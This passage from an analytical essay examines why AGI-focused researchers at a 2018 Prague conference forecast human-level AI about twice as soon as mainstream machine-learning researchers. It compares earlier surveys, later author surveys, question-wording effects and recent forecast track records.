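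The self-driving questions depend even more on their exact terms. A driverless taxi service in one part of a city could count as level 4 under one wording but not under another that required cars on general sale. The two questions also come close to testing a single opinion twice, because slow progress on self-driving would make optimists wrong about both and fast progress could make them right about both. No one can score the DeepMind question without knowing its milestones and deadline.

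The researchers could answer most of this question from their own data, which include the original wording and every respondent's answers. The preprint contains no calibration scores by conference, so readers cannot tell whether the HLAI group did better or worse than the ICML/IJCAI group, even on the deepfake and Dota 2 questions.

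## Do other surveys and later events favour either explanation?

AGI-focused groups had been giving earlier dates than other AI researchers for years before 2018, so the gap wasn't just a result of who attended the Prague conference. But the earlier surveys do little to explain it. Events since 2018 have fit early forecasts better than late ones, which gives the insight explanation some support, though less than it might seem.

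### Earlier gaps

The closest precedent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions, which Grace had studied. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reduces each prediction to a single date, roughly the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

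People made these predictions over at least 12 years, so converting the dates into waiting times requires assuming when a typical prediction was made. The AGI researchers' wait was 65% as long as the others' if a typical prediction dates from 2000, and 54% as long if it dates from 2012. Both figures are fairly close to the ratio of about a half in the 2018 survey. However, this was a collection of public statements, not a sample, and people with striking views are probably more likely to state them publicly.

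AI Impacts counted futurists separately, and their median was 2031, slightly earlier than the AGI researchers' median. Futurists probably had no technical knowledge that other AI researchers lacked, so people can evidently arrive at early dates without such knowledge. This fits selection better than insight, although the AGI researchers may have arrived at their dates in a different way.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their results allow a more direct comparison because everyone answered the same questions within about six months.

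| Group | Respondents | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | 50% chance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

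The AGI group's median wait was about 27 years, about a quarter shorter than the most-cited researchers' 37 years. The percentage difference in 2018 was twice as large. The two groups' mean dates did not differ, because some people at the AGI conferences also gave very distant dates. The comparison groups are small, so the true gap could easily have been larger or smaller.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, offering 17 options. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly, except that 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited researchers chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). People's choices also had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted. If AGI researchers had seen something in their technical work that others had missed, one might expect them to favour different methods. A tick-box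 list is a crude way to detect such a difference, so the similar answers are only slight evidence against that explanation.

The AGI group also gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching human level, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%. Nobody in 2012 had experience of what happens after human-level AI, so this disagreement seems to reflect general outlook more than knowledge.

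Three other surveys covered AGI enthusiasts alone:

| Survey | Respondents and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference | 21, on paper and not anonymous; response rate unknown | Even odds of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of Nobel-level research by 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | 35, on paper and anonymous; 41% responded | Even odds of human-level AI by 2050 |
| AGI-11 conference | 60 from over 200 registrations, by email afterwards | Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 |

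The first two rows come from Müller and Bostrom's summary, and the third from Mills (2018), in *AGI-11 survey*. The AGI-11 respondents used whatever definition of AGI they liked. These surveys had no mainstream comparison group, so they can't measure a gap, but they show how much the answer can vary among people with similar interests. Müller and Bostrom noted that the 2011 respondents were "a bit more guarded" than those of 2009, despite a large overlap between the groups.

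The gap has appeared repeatedly, so it can't be due to chance in one sample, but it would recur whether selection or insight caused it. The samples also aren't fully independent. The 2018 HLAI conference incorporated that year's AGI conference, so some people may have answered the surveys in 2009, 2012 and 2018.

### The other poll in Prague

GoodAI (the local host) and SingularityNET (a company led by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel) ran their own poll of HLAI attendees. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years. Another 28% thought it would take about 20 years, and 2% thought it would never exist.

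These answers put the median respondent's date between 10 and 20 years away. The regression in the 2018 survey implies about 23 years for a single system that can do 99% of human tasks, so the poll's median seems broadly consistent with it, though a little earlier.

However, the poll can't confirm the difference between the conferences, even if its figures are accurate, because nobody put the same question to people in Stockholm. It asked about "human-level AI", which respondents could interpret as they wished, and it seems to have asked for a date instead of the date by which they saw a 50% chance. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how the companies recruited them. A voluntary poll run by two companies that want to build AGI could easily attract the keenest attendees.

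The article also quotes guesses from speakers, some of them made in jest. Goertzel expected human-level AI in less than ten years, and Marek Rosa of GoodAI said ten when pressed for a number. John Langford of Microsoft said "maybe 20", Tomas Mikolov guessed 50, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber said between 20 and 2,000. Goertzel and Rosa, who both ran AGI companies, were near the early end, as one would expect from selection, insight or the planning fallacy.

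### How later writers used the survey

Later writers have mostly taken a single date from the survey. Hadshar's post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several earlier forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest with 169 forecasters. It lists the 2018 survey's forecast as a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2068, which is 2018 plus the pooled median of 50 years.

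Like the 2074 in AI Impacts' table, this date doesn't show the gap between the HLAI group and the other respondents. Hadshar groups the survey with others of "ML experts", although more than a quarter of the complete responses came from the HLAI conference in Prague. Applying the regression's ratio to the same 50 years would put the HLAI group's date around 2041, a very different figure to compare with the tournament's.

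*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey only in a list of earlier ones. No later work seems to analyse the difference between the conferences in detail.

### Surveys of published authors

Other researchers have contacted published authors directly instead of recruiting at conferences. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. One in five responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in six venues and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

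When researchers invite people from a list of authors, interest in AGI doesn't affect who is invited. It can still affect who replies, but researchers can look for signs of that. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were cited less than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics, but saw no worrying bias. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand. Only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have dominated the sample. Both surveys still reflect who chooses to go into AI research, and neither included a separate AGI group.

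Some of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed had published at the Stockholm ICML where Gruetzemacher and his co-authors recruited. The two surveys also used similar definitions. Zhang's respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060, about 41 years after the survey, machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2018 survey's pooled median for narrow systems that do 90% of tasks was 25 years.

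The wording of the questions, rather than enthusiasts among the conference attendees, could account for this. Some of the 2019 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, as everyone did in 2018. Others gave the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format produced forecasts 57% shorter than the second. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found the same pattern, with a 50% chance after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second.

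So a change of wording can halve people's forecasts even when they have learned nothing new about AI. This can't explain the gap between Stockholm and Prague, since both groups gave years for fixed probabilities. But it shows that people's forecasts change easily, and that a small influence might be enough to produce a twofold difference.

There is also a regional gap of the same size. In the 2019 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave forecasts 49% shorter than those who took it in North America, although the difference wasn't significant once Zhang and colleagues accounted for question format. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the Asian-educated group expected machines to outperform humans significantly sooner. A gap can evidently persist across several surveys without showing which group is right.

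### Has the mainstream moved towards the early forecasts?

If the HLAI group knew something in 2018 that other researchers had yet to learn, the others' forecasts should have moved towards the group's dates as the evidence spread. To some extent they have. In 2022, published authors gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060, a date that had moved by only one year since 2016. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047.

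The HLAI group's estimated date for a 50% chance of a single system that does 99% of tasks was about 2044. By this comparison, mainstream researchers' forecasts moved most of the way towards the HLAI group's in five years.

But the 2023 respondents gave a very different answer when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. They put the odds of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2116 at 50%. That date was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but still much later than the HLAI group's dates. Of the 18 narrower milestones that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023.

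The gap also remains in a more recent panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collected forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Allowing for the other 20%, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The definition is demanding, but these experts had seen eight more years of progress than the people surveyed in Prague.

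Changes of opinion don't show whose forecasts were right. Published researchers may have moved closer to the HLAI group because large language models surprised both groups.

### Who has been right so far?

The short-term record favours the optimists more clearly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

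The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Published researchers had also underestimated progress on easier tasks. As 80,000 Hours points out, in 2022 they expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

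Todd's ranking is the best evidence here for insight, because the people closest to building advanced AI ranked highest. But when progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, the most optimistic group will have the best record whatever the source of its optimism. Seeing how accurate the same groups were in a period when AI progressed more slowly than expected would help distinguish knowledge from temperament.

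Some AGI-focused forecasters have been too early even in these conditions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they had shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, after an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They call that speed-up "very unexpected", although they were already among the most bullish forecasters.

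Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily produce a large gap between groups' forecasts, either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups for the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists gave slow progress 39% on average, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%. Among 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The specialists differed among themselves far more than the other groups' averages did. This resembles the 2018 survey, where the conference respondents attended explained only a small part of the variation in their forecasts, though the 2026 study's horizon of about five years leaves less room for groups to diverge.

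### Would an accurate forecast show insight?

The HLAI group's median forecast was that AI could feasibly do 90% of human tasks within 15 years, by 2033, so it is too early to score. It may be hard to score even then, because there is no agreed list of human tasks and no agreed test of whether AI can do one. The date for the pooled forecast, 40% of tasks by 2023, has already passed, and nobody can say whether it was right. According to a figure Todd cites, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, but that measures use, while the 2018 respondents were forecasting what AI could feasibly do.

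If someone settles the measurement problem and AI reaches 90% by 2033, the result would favour insight over selection by only about two to one. The HLAI group's median respondent gave this a 50% chance, while the pooled medians for narrow systems, 10% after 10 years and 50% after 25, imply roughly 25% after 15. The pooled forecast is the better guide if selection explains the gap, and the HLAI group's forecast is better if insight does. Having 45 people in the HLAI group doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they were all forecasting the same event.

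A group can also get the date right for the wrong reasons. In 2018 at least one speaker thought nearly everyone at the HLAI conference saw deep learning as lacking key ingredients for AGI. Goertzel said the core algorithms probably existed already but researchers needed to connect them in different ways. Todd attributes recent progress to larger-scale training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computing power while a model is answering, and software that lets models act as agents. Some of these might count as the missing ingredients. But if people in Prague expected AGI soon because they believed in brain-inspired architectures, and large neural networks produced it first, they would have been right about the timing without foreseeing how it would happen.
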